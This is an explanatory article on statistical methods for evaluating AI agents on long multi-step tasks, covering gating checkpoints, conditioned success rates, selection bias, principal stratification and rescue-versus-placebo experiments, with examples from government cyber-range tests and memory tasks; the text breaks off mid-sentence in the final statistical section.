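# Modifying evaluation tasks to help AI agents past early failures

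## What does it mean to help an agent past an early failure?

To evaluate an AI agent, an evaluator gives a language model a task, some tools and a limit on time or computation, then looks at how far the model gets. Companies and governments run such tests partly to find out whether a model could do something dangerous by itself, such as breaking into a company's network. Many of these tasks are long, and an agent that fails near the start never attempts the later steps, which may have been the reason for the test. The evaluator can leave the result alone or change the task so that the agent gets further, but the new result won't measure quite the same thing.

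The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, met this problem in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI has models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, ends in an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment in a plant. Mythos Preview did not finish the range. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model got stuck on the range's IT sections, meaning the ordinary computer network, and warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. The test therefore produced almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack those systems.

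OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards, did not finish the Cooling Tower range either, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet done so. The first completions came in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December 2026, used a different range.

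Three completions prove that the newer version can carry out the industrial part at least some of the time, but not how reliably, because AISI did not state how many of the ten attempts reached the industrial equipment. If only the three successful attempts did, the model never failed there; if all ten did, it failed there seven times. The May result also doesn't show whether the April version could have completed the industrial part, since the newer version may have improved at ordinary networks, industrial systems or both. These possibilities have quite different implications for someone judging whether a model endangers a power plant.

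### Why an early failure hides later skill

An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts it repeatedly and carries out its actions. A run is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. These limits can greatly affect the result. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, a paper on why security agents fail, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) stopped their main runs after 90 commands, 120 model turns, or 12 consecutive errors in the format the scaffold requires for actions. An agent can reach the error limit without showing how well it understands security. AISI's ranges allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress with more tokens when it reached that limit.

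Runs of the same task differ, partly because the model may choose a different action on a second try, and sometimes because the task's passwords, addresses and hidden values change from run to run. Shao and colleagues control this second source of variation by generating each task's details from a seed, a number that determines what those details are, so that several runs can use exactly the same instance.

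The end-to-end result is the share of all unmodified, unassisted runs that complete the whole task. For the newer Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, it is 3 in 10.

On a long task this figure can be low even for an agent that is good at every part of it. Suppose there are ten steps and the agent completes each one 95% of the time once it gets there. Its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

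so it fails the task four times in ten. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated corporate network attack "The Last Ones", the same reliability gives about 19%. More generally, write $p_k$ for the chance of completing step $k$ in a run that has completed every step before it. Then

$$P(\text{finish}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

The end-to-end result estimates only the product of the steps' success rates. That product can be low because every step is slightly unreliable, or because one step in ten is very unreliable and the rest almost always succeed.

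A step that the agent usually fails limits what the evaluator can learn most when it comes early, because few runs reach the later steps. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on nine steps of a ten-step task, but only 20% of the time on step two. About 13% of runs finish, and only about 14% reach step nine, so a batch of ten runs will typically include one or two attempts at that step. If the agent's success rate on step nine fell from 95% to 50%, the end-to-end rate would fall from 13% to 7%. In ten runs, the expected number of completions would drop from 1.3 to 0.7, which is too small a difference to detect.

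A run that stops at step two gives no direct evidence about how the model would do at step nine. If the steps are similar, weakness on early ones is often a fair reason to expect weakness on later ones. That inference is much less useful for Cooling Tower, where the later part requires knowledge of industrial equipment that the earlier part may not test.

Counting completed steps helps somewhat. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18 each. If those runs took the steps in order, a typical failure left around 14 steps untried. The average of 22 is a decent measure of progress, but not of how well the agent would have done on those 14 steps.

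### Checkpoints, gates and exposure

To separate early failures from late ones, an evaluator needs to know where each run stopped. A checkpoint is a point in a task that the evaluator can confirm the agent reached by checking the record of the run. Shao and colleagues credit a checkpoint only when the record contains the evidence itself, such as a command's output or a service's reply, so an agent gets no credit for only trying the right action.

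In their main task, the agent has to explore a small set of network services and find a value that the task's generator has placed there. It then carries out a fixed series of 2, 8 or 20 other actions, depending on the variant, before using the value to obtain the final result. The task tests whether the agent can retain a piece of information and use it later. The first checkpoint is discovering a service, the third is seeing the exact value, the eighth is reusing it correctly, and the tenth is obtaining the final result.

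The third is the one that matters here. An agent that never saw the value cannot have forgotten it, and a run without that checkpoint is therefore no test of memory, however badly it ends. Shao and colleagues call such a point the gating checkpoint: the earliest checkpoint at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability under study. Reaching it is exposure. (In their own runs, many of the weaker model's failures came before exposure.)

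The gate in a task depends on which ability the evaluator wants to measure. If the same evaluator wanted to study how well agents explore a network, the task would test that ability from the start, and those same failures would count in full. Another task by Shao and colleagues tests how an agent adapts to uncertain outcomes. Its gate is the first valid outcome from the approach the agent is supposed to try first.

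Choosing the gate also takes some judgement. For industrial skill on Cooling Tower, one candidate would be the first moment at which the agent can exchange messages with the control equipment. With a much earlier gate, such as a foothold in the office network, ordinary IT failures count against the agent's industrial skill. If the gate comes only after the agent has sent a working command to a controller, the evaluator excludes the runs in which the agent lacked that skill. Checkpoints also need not come in a strict order, as Shao and colleagues point out for their own tasks, so an evaluator who uses one as a gate has to make sure that the agent cannot bypass it by another route.

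### Four things an evaluator can do

Suppose an agent attempts a long, unmodified task ten times without help. Four runs reach the checkpoint that the agent must pass to continue, and three of those four finish the task.

The evaluator can report all the runs as they are, which gives an end-to-end success rate of 30% (3 out of 10). This measures how often the model does the whole job alone with this scaffold and this budget. It counts all seven failures equally, although six came before the gate and one after.

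The evaluator can also report success among the runs that got far enough. This is the conditioned result, the success rate among unmodified runs that reached the gating checkpoint, and here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The exposure rate, 4 out of 10, ties the two figures together:

$$\underbrace{0.40}_{\text{exposure}} \times \underbrace{0.75}_{\text{conditioned}} = \underbrace{0.30}_{\text{end-to-end}}$$

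This step requires no new runs, only checkpoints in the old ones. Shao and colleagues describe it as "diagnostic rather than corrective". The early failures stay in the end-to-end result, and nobody alters the task to help agents through the gate. However, the 75% figure rests on only four runs, so it rules out very little. A standard exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 4 is 19% to 99%, compared with 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10. The four runs are also only those that passed the gate, so they may have faced easier instances than the other six.

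An evaluator who gives the agent information or tools that the original task withholds has to run it again from the original beginning, preferably on the same ten seeds. The share of new runs that finish is an assisted result, and the ten old runs, which had no help, serve as the comparison. A hint can be small. Shao and colleagues noticed an agent that kept trying to log in to a machine over SSH, a protocol for remote access, when it needed to get the information through the web services. Their message told the agent which services used which protocol. It did not reveal the hidden value, its location or any password, so the agent still had to find the value, remember it and use it.

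The evaluator can also use an intermediate start, which means beginning a run from a later state of the task that the agent did not reach in that run. This also requires new runs. Before them, someone has to put the network into the state it would be in just past the gate, with the right access open and the right files in place, and decide what the agent will know about how that state came about. If the evaluator then starts ten runs there and eight finish, the 80% is a success rate for the rest of the task from that prepared state. It is neither an end-to-end result nor a conditioned result, because no agent reached the starting point through its own work in those runs.

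One reason to help an agent past an early failure is cost. With an exposure rate of 40%, an evaluator who wants ten observations of the later ability needs about 25 unmodified runs. If only one run in twenty gets through, the number is 200. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median in AISI's December tests was 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. Two hundred runs at that price would cost about $86,000, though runs that die early would presumably be cheaper. If no run ever gets through, as may have happened on Cooling Tower in April, the conditioned result is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Repeating the same test is then unlikely to help, and to learn about the later part the evaluator has to help the agent, move the start or wait for a better model.

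Task designers choose where a task begins. Both of AISI's earlier ranges start after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. A completed run of The Last Ones is therefore an end-to-end success on the range, but it starts partway through a real intrusion, after the break-in.

The December tests went further in this direction by accident. They used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. The agents were supposed to start outside, break into some externally reachable machines, and work inwards to the administrator account of the research department's network. A misconfigured router let them fake connections from inside the range and reach protected internal systems directly, without taking over the outer machines first. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of 11, with a twelfth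 cut short by an unrelated technical fault, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol finished none.

AISI described the starting position as one of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The agents still had no login credentials and had plenty left to do, so the perfect scores are strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do once they can reach the internal systems. The scores don't show that either model could have broken in through the outer machines, because no run required this. For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and use two separate starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

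## What can unmodified runs show about the later parts of a task?

Before changing a task, an evaluator can look more closely at the existing runs. Shao and colleagues did this for their state-reuse task, in which the agent has to use a value it found 2, 8 or 20 actions earlier. They ran two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five seeds for each of the three gaps. Pro finished all 15 runs and Flash finished 5.

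Flash finished 5 of its 15 runs, so its end-to-end result is 33%. However, nine of its ten failures came before it had anything to remember. It saw the value in only 6 runs and finished 5 of them, so its conditioned result is 83%. Anyone who saw only the end-to-end scores would probably conclude that Flash is bad at remembering things.

With only six runs, an exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 goes from 36% to almost 100%. The runs are also unevenly spread across the versions. Flash reached the gate once in five tries on the short version, once on the medium version and four times on the long one. The extra length can't have caused this, because the agent meets the additional actions only after it has seen the value, so the difference is probably mostly luck. But it means that four of the six runs behind the 83% come from the version with the most work between seeing the value and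 using it.

A larger batch supports the same reading. Shao and colleagues later ran Flash on 92 new seeds of the medium version, as the no-message arm of an experiment on hints described in the next section. Excluding two runs that failed for technical reasons, 65 of 90 reached the gate, and 63 of those 65 finished, so Flash can evidently hold on to the value once it has it. The exposure rate was 72%, though, compared with 1 in 5 in the earlier runs of the medium version. If the true rate had been 72% all along, there was only about a 2% chance that at most one of five runs would reach the gate. Whatever the reason for the difference, five runs per version were a poor guide to how often Flash gets through.

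The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same 92 seeds, had nearly the opposite problem. It almost always saw the value, but it went on to finish in only 90 (36%) of the 249 runs where it saw it. (This count pools runs with and without an inserted message, so it isn't strictly a conditioned result.) Most of its failures therefore came after the gate. They aren't necessarily failures of memory, because an agent past the gate still has to learn how to reach the next service, complete the series of actions and log in at the end. Shao and colleagues did not establish which of these went wrong.

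### Three tasks that measured less than intended

Shao and colleagues built three other task families, and in each of them the checkpoints exposed a problem with the task itself.

Delayed Secret Reuse was an earlier attempt at a memory test, in which the agent discovers a secret in a configuration file and has to use it much later. Flash finished 4 of 5 short runs and 2 of 5 long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs, but three of them stopped at a stage present only in the long version, where the agent has to discover a route to the next service. In the two runs that passed this stage, Flash used the secret correctly. Because the long version changed both the delay and the amount of exploration, comparing the two versions can't show whether the longer delay caused forgetting.

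The conditioned result also depends on the choice of gate. For the long version, it is 2 out of 5 if the gate is finding the secret, and Flash still appears forgetful, but it is 2 out of 2 if the gate comes after the route discovery.

Strategy Recovery tests whether an agent abandons an approach that doesn't work and switches to a fallback that requires six actions in the right order. The preferred approach works in one version, fails with a clear error in another, and fails ambiguously in a third. Both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in every version, 30 runs out of 30. The task may be sound, but it can't distinguish the two models because there are no failures to locate.

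The last family, Ambiguous-Outcome Adaptation, tests what an agent does after its preferred approach returns an unclear response. In one version a second try would succeed, and in another the response stays unclear. The evaluator can compare the two versions only if agents try again. In 20 runs, none reached a second unclear response; the agents generally switched to a different approach after the first.

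Flash reached the first valid outcome in 8 of 10 runs and Pro in all 10, and all 18 of those runs finished, so the conditioned result is 100%. These runs don't show how well either model handles a retry, because the gate marked the first unclear response and the intended comparison began at the second. An evaluator who wants to study a particular branch of a task needs a checkpoint on that branch. Seeing no retries in 20 runs also doesn't prove that these agents never retry, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

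### Who gets through the gate

Flash's 5 out of 6 doesn't show that Flash would finish about 83% of its runs if somebody removed the early obstacle. Conditioning is meant to locate failures, not to correct the score, and the runs that reach a gate are not a random sample of all the runs.

Suppose half the instances of a task are easy and half are hard. On easy instances, the agent passes the early stage in 90% of runs and finishes 90% of those. On hard instances, it passes the early stage in 10% of runs and finishes 20% of those. With 100 runs on each kind, the expected counts are as follows.

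| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reach the gate | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Finish the task | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Would finish if all were carried past the gate | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The end-to-end result is 83 out of 200, or 41.5%, and the conditioned result is 83 out of 100, or 83%. If the evaluator could get every run past the gate without changing the late-stage success rates, 110 out of 200 would finish, or 55%.

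The forecast of 83% is too high because easy instances make up half of the task but nine tenths of the runs that reach the gate. The 100 runs that stopped early were mostly on hard instances, and only 27 of them would have finished if they had reached the gate.

Suppose that a hint gets every run through the early stage and changes nothing afterwards. Overall success rises from 41.5% to 55%, while success among the runs that get past that stage falls from 83% to 55%. An evaluator who tracked only the conditioned result would think that the hint had made the agent worse at the late stage, although its late-stage ability is the same on every instance. The conditioned result would fall in the same way, without any hint, for a new model that had improved only at the early stage.

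This may explain some of the drop in success past the gate, from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not all of it. The older model finished 63 of its 90 valid unassisted runs, and 25 never reached the gate. Even if those 25 had all been carried past the gate and then failed, its success rate would still have been 70%. The newer model's rate was far lower, so it must have been less reliable after the gate.

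The size of the distortion has a simple formula. For each instance $i$, let $e_i$ be the chance of reaching the gate and $l_i$ the chance of finishing from there. With enough runs spread evenly over the instances, the conditioned result approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}(e_i l_i)}{\mathrm{mean}(e_i)} = \mathrm{mean}(l_i) + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(e_i, l_i)}{\mathrm{mean}(e_i)}.$$

In the example this is $0.55 + 0.14/0.50 = 0.83$. The two rates agree only if the instances where the agent easily passes the early stage are no easier or harder than average later on. One would usually expect the covariance to be positive, because a larger or better defended network is harder throughout. But it can be negative. If small networks were quick to explore but well secured at the end, so that the late-stage rates in the example were swapped, the conditioned rate would be 27%, while the rate for all runs would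 still be 55%.

Selection also happens among runs of the same instance. Under the limit of 90 commands, an agent that sees the value at command 20 has 70 commands left, while one that sees it at command 85 can hardly complete eight more actions and a login. Runs that reach the gate probably tend to be quicker, so they have more commands left than the failed runs would have had if they had reached it.

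Without running anything new, an evaluator can at least put limits on the missing number. The lowest possible rate assumes that every run that stopped early would have failed anyway, and the highest assumes that every one of them would have finished. For the worked example the limits are 41.5% and 91.5%. For Flash's first 15 runs they are 33% and 93%, and for the later 90 they are 70% and 98%. The distance between the limits is always the share of runs that never reached the gate. If no run reaches it, the limits are 0% and 100%. (These limits also take for granted that being carried past the gate would not change the outcome of the runs that got there by themselves.)

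Evaluators can get a more accurate estimate by running each seed many times, calculating the late-stage success rate for each instance, and averaging those rates with equal weight. In the example, this recovers the correct 55%. The method works only if some runs pass the early stage on every instance. If the chance of passing is 10% on a hard instance, ten runs will produce an average of one that reaches the late stage, and about a third of the time none will. The method also assumes that, on a given instance, the runs that pass are no better placed for the late stage than the others would have been, and the command limit alone makes that doubtful.

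### Comparing the runs that got through

Evaluators often want to compare two models, two scaffolds, or runs with and without a hint. Limiting the comparison to runs that reached the gate, because only those seem to test the late-stage ability, can bias the result, since whatever differs between the two conditions may also change which runs reach the gate.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, where the treatment is whatever the experimenter varies. The mistake is common even among professional experimenters. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 (46.7%) had selected or adjusted their data using a variable that the treatment could have affected.

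Their example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher assigns students to the class at random, measures their interest in politics afterwards, and compares turnout among the students with low interest. If the class works, it raises interest among the students who were open to persuasion, who tend to come from better-off families. The students who still have low interest after the class are therefore unusually hard to reach, while the low-interest students who never took it include many who could have been persuaded. Low-interest students who took the class may therefore vote less than those who didn't, even if the class reduced no one's turnout.

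Montgomery and colleagues also produced the effect in a real experiment with about 1,200 online participants. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who placed themselves close to the judge ideologically, it appeared to *raise* support by 0.26 points, a statistically significant result. The information had made her seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative to begin with than those who felt close to her in the other group. Randomisation had made the two halves comparable, but selecting participants by a judgement they made afterwards made the groups different again.

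The hint in the worked example has the same structure. Among runs past the gate, nine tenths of the unaided runs are on easy instances, compared with half of the aided runs, so the gap between them (83% against 55%) mostly reflects the difference in instances. Equal exposure rates would not make the comparison safe, because two models could each reach the gate in 60% of runs but on different instances. Montgomery and colleagues make this point about attention checks in surveys, where different kinds of people can pass under two treatments even when the pass rates are equal.

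They advise using characteristics measured before the treatment, rather than selecting on anything the treatment could affect. For agents, these characteristics could be the size of the generated network or a human's rating of its difficulty. An evaluator can report results separately for large and small networks without this problem, because the network's size was fixed before the agent's first action.

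### Why matching the seeds is not enough

Unlike political scientists, evaluators of agents can give two agents exactly the same instance. They could compare Flash's six runs past the gate with Pro's runs on the same six seeds instead of with all 15 of Pro's runs. This would remove differences between instances, but not between lucky and unlucky runs of the same instance. Pro finished every run, so the choice of comparison makes no difference here.

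Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, works this out for a closely related design. To test whether an agent benefits from a library of skills (reusable instructions or programs that it can choose to load), researchers sometimes run each task once with the library and once without, then keep only the tasks on which the agent looked something up. Looking something up is an event within the run, as reaching a gate is.

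Write $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for the outcomes of the runs with and without the library, $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ for the average outcomes over many such runs of task $x$, and $R_1 = 1$ if the agent used the library in the first run. Zhang splits the average difference on the tasks that remain into three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R_1 = 1] ={}& E[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1] \\
&+ E[Y_1 - \mu_1(x) \mid R_1 = 1] \\
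&- E[Y_0 - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1].
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the real benefit of having the library on the kinds of tasks where the agent tends to use it. The middle line is luck in the run with the library, and it is positive if agents look things up more often in runs that are going well. The bottom line is luck in the other run, and it is zero if the two runs are independent for a given task.

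Zhang uses a fair coin to show how large the bias can be. All tasks are identical, the library is useless, and each run succeeds only if its own coin lands heads. The agent happens to consult the library exactly when its coin lands heads. On tasks where it consults the library, the run with the library always succeeds, while the independent run without it succeeds half the time. The library therefore appears to add 50 percentage points to the success rate, although it has no effect. This apparent benefit would vanish if both runs used the same coin. Researchers sometimes try to arrange this by giving both runs the same random seed for the model's sampling, but the two prompts differ, so it is hard to know how much luck the runs share. Zhang makes no claim about how large the bias is in published studies.

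With a gate, the direction of the bias is easier to predict. A run that doesn't pass the gate can't finish (assuming there is no way around it), so selecting the runs that passed always selects the luckier ones. For example, suppose two copies of the same model each pass the gate half the time on every seed and always finish after passing. If we keep only the seeds on which copy A passed, copy A has a success rate of 100% and copy B has 50% on the same seeds. Keeping only the seeds on which both passed would be fairer to B, but both sets of runs would then be selected for luck, and the two biases may not cancel if one model passes more often than the other.

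The choice of comparison can change the sign of a result. Zhang discusses an experiment by Cho and Park in which runs that retrieved a skill did better than runs that didn't. But when Cho and Park compared the runs with retrieval to runs of the same tasks without any skills, the runs with retrieval did worse. Much of the apparent advantage had come from differences in difficulty between the tasks where the agent chose to retrieve a skill and the tasks where it didn't. The negative figure still includes the luck terms above, and Cho and Park describe it as specific to their protocol.

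### What principal stratification can repair

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment affects whether patients survive. They can't measure its effect on survivors' quality of life simply by comparing survivors in the two arms of the trial. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) explain in *Identification multiplicity across study designs* that the treated and untreated survivors are different populations, and the difference between them need not be a causal effect in either.

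Principal stratification sorts the patients by what would happen to them under *both* treatments. For agents with and without a hint, this gives four groups: runs that would reach the gate with or without the hint, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Comparing hinted and unhinted runs within the first group is fair because membership doesn't depend on whether a run actually received the hint. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) likens membership in such a group to a characteristic the patient had before the trial.

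This gives the evaluator a well-defined question about late-stage ability, but it is harder to answer because the evaluator can't see which group a run belongs to. An aided run that passes the gate may have needed the hint or may have passed without it. With random assignment, the evaluator can measure how many runs pass in each condition but not how many would pass in both, and so can usually put only upper and lower bounds on the effect for runs that would pass either way.

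Those bounds can be very wide. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator does 200 runs without the hint and 200 with it, and knows that the hint never prevents a run from getting through. Without the hint, 100 runs reach the gate and 83 finish. With it, all 200 reach the gate and 110 finish, and 100 of the 200 belong to the either-way group. Those 100 could all be among the finishers, or they could include all 90 failures, so their success rate with the hint is somewhere between 10% and 100%, compared with 83% without it. The hint's true effect on late-stage success in this group is zero by construction, but the evaluator can conclude only that it lies between −73 and +17 percentage points.

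Extra assumptions can narrow this. According to *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021), researchers must make assumptions about the shared causes of survival and the later outcome, even after random assignment. For agents, instance difficulty is an obvious shared cause, and evaluators can measure it by repeating seeds in both conditions. But Zhang points out that a patient's group is supposed to be a stable fact about the patient, whereas an agent may get through on one run of a task and fail on the next. An evaluator who asks whether a particular run would have reached the gate with a hint has to specify which random choices the hypothetical run would share with the real one.

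Even a perfect solution would cover only runs that get through without help. The evaluator was originally concerned about the runs that don't, such as Flash's nine early failures on the state-reuse task, and principal stratification excludes those from the either-way group by definition. García Meixide and Ríos Insua mention the alternative of redefining the outcome to include death. For agents, that means counting every run that misses the gate as a failure. This gives the end-to-end result again, which doesn't measure late-stage skill on its own.

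### Runs that finish before the event

A run can also miss the point of interest because the agent has already finished. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to count such runs in *SWE-Shift*, a benchmark that tests how coding agents cope when something changes mid-task, for example when a collaborator edits the same code or a test result goes out of date. The agent works normally up to a scheduled point. The benchmark's software then saves the complete state and continues the run from it twice, once without the change (Clean) and once with it (Shifted). Each of the 120 scenarios has nine scheduled points, giving 1,080 cells for each of 17 agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of Clean continuations and 24.79% of Shifted ones.

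The scheduled point depends on the number of actions the agent has taken, so a fast agent may complete the task before the change is due. It would be odd to call this a failure to cope with change, and equally odd to call it a success at coping. Huang and colleagues replay the finished work and check it, then use two scores that treat it differently. The Paired Success Rate gives credit if both continuations succeed *or* the agent had correctly finished beforehand. The Conditional Retention Rate divides the cells in which both continuations succeed by those in which the Clean one succeeds, and gives early finishing no credit in the numerator:

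$$\text{PSR} = \mathrm{mean}(R + P), \qquad \text{CRR} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{mean}(C)}.$$

Here $R$ marks a cell where both continuations succeed, $P$ a verified early finish and $C$ a Clean success. The means give equal weight to each of the 12 kinds of change.

An agent that often finishes early could get very different scores from the same runs, depending on how they are scored. Suppose that out of 100 equally weighted cells, it finishes 40 before the change is due. In the remaining 60, it succeeds in the Clean continuation 45 times and in both continuations 15 times. Its paired success rate is 55% (40 + 15 out of 100), and its conditional retention is 33% (15 out of 45). Dropping the early finishes would lower the paired success rate to 25% (15 out of 60), and counting them as failures would lower it to 15%. If the early finishes were mostly on easy tasks, dropping them would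 also leave this agent with a harder set of tasks than a slower agent.

The choice made little difference to the strongest agents' scores. The credit for early finishing is an agent's paired success rate minus its rate of joint success, which is its Clean rate multiplied by its retention rate. This credit is less than one percentage point for all 17 agents and rounds to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but it makes up a larger share of the weakest agents' scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which both have paired success rates of about 2% or lower, roughly a quarter of the score comes from tasks that ended before anything changed. MiniMax-M3 has a higher paired success rate (6.20%) than Shifted success rate (5.97%), which would be impossible without the credit.

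Clinical researchers call such an event an intercurrent event. Zhang cites a guideline for drug trials that requires researchers to specify how they handle these events as part of the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For agents, Zhang includes running out of budget and technical breakdowns among these events. Shao and colleagues recorded breakdowns separately from the agent's failures and did not repeat those runs, so their batch of 92 seeds yielded 90 usable runs.

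The retention rate has the selection problem of any conditioned result, since it covers only the Clean continuations in which a model succeeded. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest rate, at 34.63%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 30.20%, but this doesn't show that Kimi-K2.6 copes better with change. It succeeded in only 20.50% of Clean continuations, presumably the easier ones, while GPT-6 Astra's rate covers more than three times as much of the benchmark. In absolute terms, GPT-6 Astra's paired success rate was almost three times as high, at 20.34% against 7.10%.

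Randomness also lowers retention. The two continuations share a history and a workspace, but Huang and colleagues did not control the model's randomness after the split. If an agent finishes half the time from some saved state and the change makes no difference, only half of its Clean successes will be paired with a Shifted success, so its retention will be 50%. Randomness can't explain GPT-6 Astra's fall from 67% to 25%, since a harmless change would leave those two rates about equal, but it does affect how to interpret the 30% retention. A second Clean continuation from each saved state would show how often the agent repeats its own success when nothing changes, and the 30% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

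## How can an evaluator test whether one obstacle caused the failures?

Checkpoints show where runs stop, but not why. Shao and colleagues saw repeated SSH logins in the transcripts and suspected that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the gate because it had confused two protocols. But an agent that was failing for another reason might also keep trying the login, and clearing up the confusion would not help it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. To do that, an evaluator has to remove the suspected cause and run the agent again.

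Tests often fail to confirm explanations taken from transcripts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose what went wrong in failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents cooperate on tasks such as web research. They then edited the plan or instruction at the suspected step and reran the system from there three times. Across three sets of tasks, only 15% to 35% of the edits led to success in at least two of the three reruns. Another 14% to 24% of the explanations were wrong by Ma and colleagues' criteria, because the agents followed the edited instruction and still made little or no progress. One of these explanations was that an agent couldn't find a data file, although it had already opened the file. Most of the remaining tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the new instruction.

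An agent may succeed on a rerun by luck, even if the edit to the task did nothing. Ma and colleagues compared the edited reruns with the original failure, which doesn't rule this out. An agent that finishes a task half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding in at least two of three reruns after a useless edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the term "null intervention" for letting the agent decide again with nothing else changed. An evaluator needs a comparison like this to know how much of an improvement comes from the edit.

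### A first attempt that came too late

Shao and colleagues' first intervention addressed memory. Late in the task, they gave the agent the value it had already seen, which should help if it had forgotten. They tried this on five seeds, pairing each run that would receive the value with one that would receive an uninformative message. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only two of the five pairs, and all four of those runs finished the task.

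This result provides almost no evidence about whether the reminder works, because in no pair did one run succeed and the other fail. A larger sample wouldn't have helped much. Flash later finished about 97% of its runs once it had seen the value, so a reminder could have added about three percentage points at most. Because the failures were happening before the reminder could arrive, Shao and colleagues moved the intervention to the start of the task and aimed it at the confusion over protocols.

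### The rescue and placebo design

In the revised experiment, each seed gets three runs. The baseline run receives no message. The rescue run receives a message that should remove the suspected obstacle by identifying which services use HTTP (the protocol of the web) and which one uses SSH. The placebo run receives a message with the same structure and length but no useful information about protocols. All three runs use the same task instance, model, scaffold and limits.

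The placebo is needed because any message might change what an agent does, for example by interrupting a repetitive loop or distracting the agent from a good plan. Comparing rescue runs with baseline runs would mix these effects with the effect of the information. Comparing them with placebo runs avoids this because both get a message at the same moment. The rescue message also has to contain as little as possible. If it had revealed where the value was, more runs would have found it whether or not protocols were the problem.

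Both messages arrive after the agent's second completed command. Practically every run gets that far, so the evaluator doesn't lose most of the sample as in the first attempt. The message also can't affect whether a run reaches this point, because it hasn't arrived yet. Restricting the analysis to runs that reach it is therefore safe, unlike restricting it to runs past the gate.

Shao and colleagues named one primary outcome in advance, which was whether the run reached the gate by seeing the exact value. They chose this over finishing the task because the message addresses discovery, while finishing also depends on everything that comes later. Choosing beforehand matters because the task has many checkpoints. An evaluator who tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive, and could then describe that outcome as the one of interest.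 (The chance is lower for checkpoints, which tend to rise and fall together, but the temptation is the same.)

They also finalized the messages, the order of the runs and the analysis plan before the main study. The software stored a cryptographic digest of each message, a short code that changes if the text changes, and blocked any message that no longer matched its digest. Each run left a permanent record, so nobody could secretly repeat a failed run.

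In a pilot on five seeds before the main study, 5 of 5 rescue runs reached the gate, compared with 4 of 5 placebo runs and 2 of 5 baseline runs. Comparing only the rescue and baseline runs would have suggested that the information had a strong effect. Compared with the placebo, the information made a difference on only one seed, and most of the gain seemed to come from receiving any message at all. That impression was also wrong, because in the main study placebo runs reached the gate slightly less often than baseline runs (55 of 85 against 62 of 85). Shao and colleagues used the pilot only to settle the design and calculate how many seeds they needed, and kept its results out of the main analysis.

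### What the message did for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The main study used 92 new seeds with three runs each, for a total of 276 runs. Technical faults spoiled five placebo runs and two baseline runs, which left 87 seeds with usable rescue and placebo runs. Among these seeds, 83 rescue runs (95.4%) and 57 placebo runs (65.5%) reached the gate. The paired results were as follows.

| | Placebo run reached the gate | Placebo run did not | Total |
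|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue run reached the gate | 54 | 29 | 83 |
| Rescue run did not | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 30 | 87 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs in which the two runs differ, called discordant pairs. There are 32 of them, 29 in favour of the rescue message and 3 in favour of the placebo. If the content of the message made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The $p$-value is the chance that 32 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3, in either direction:

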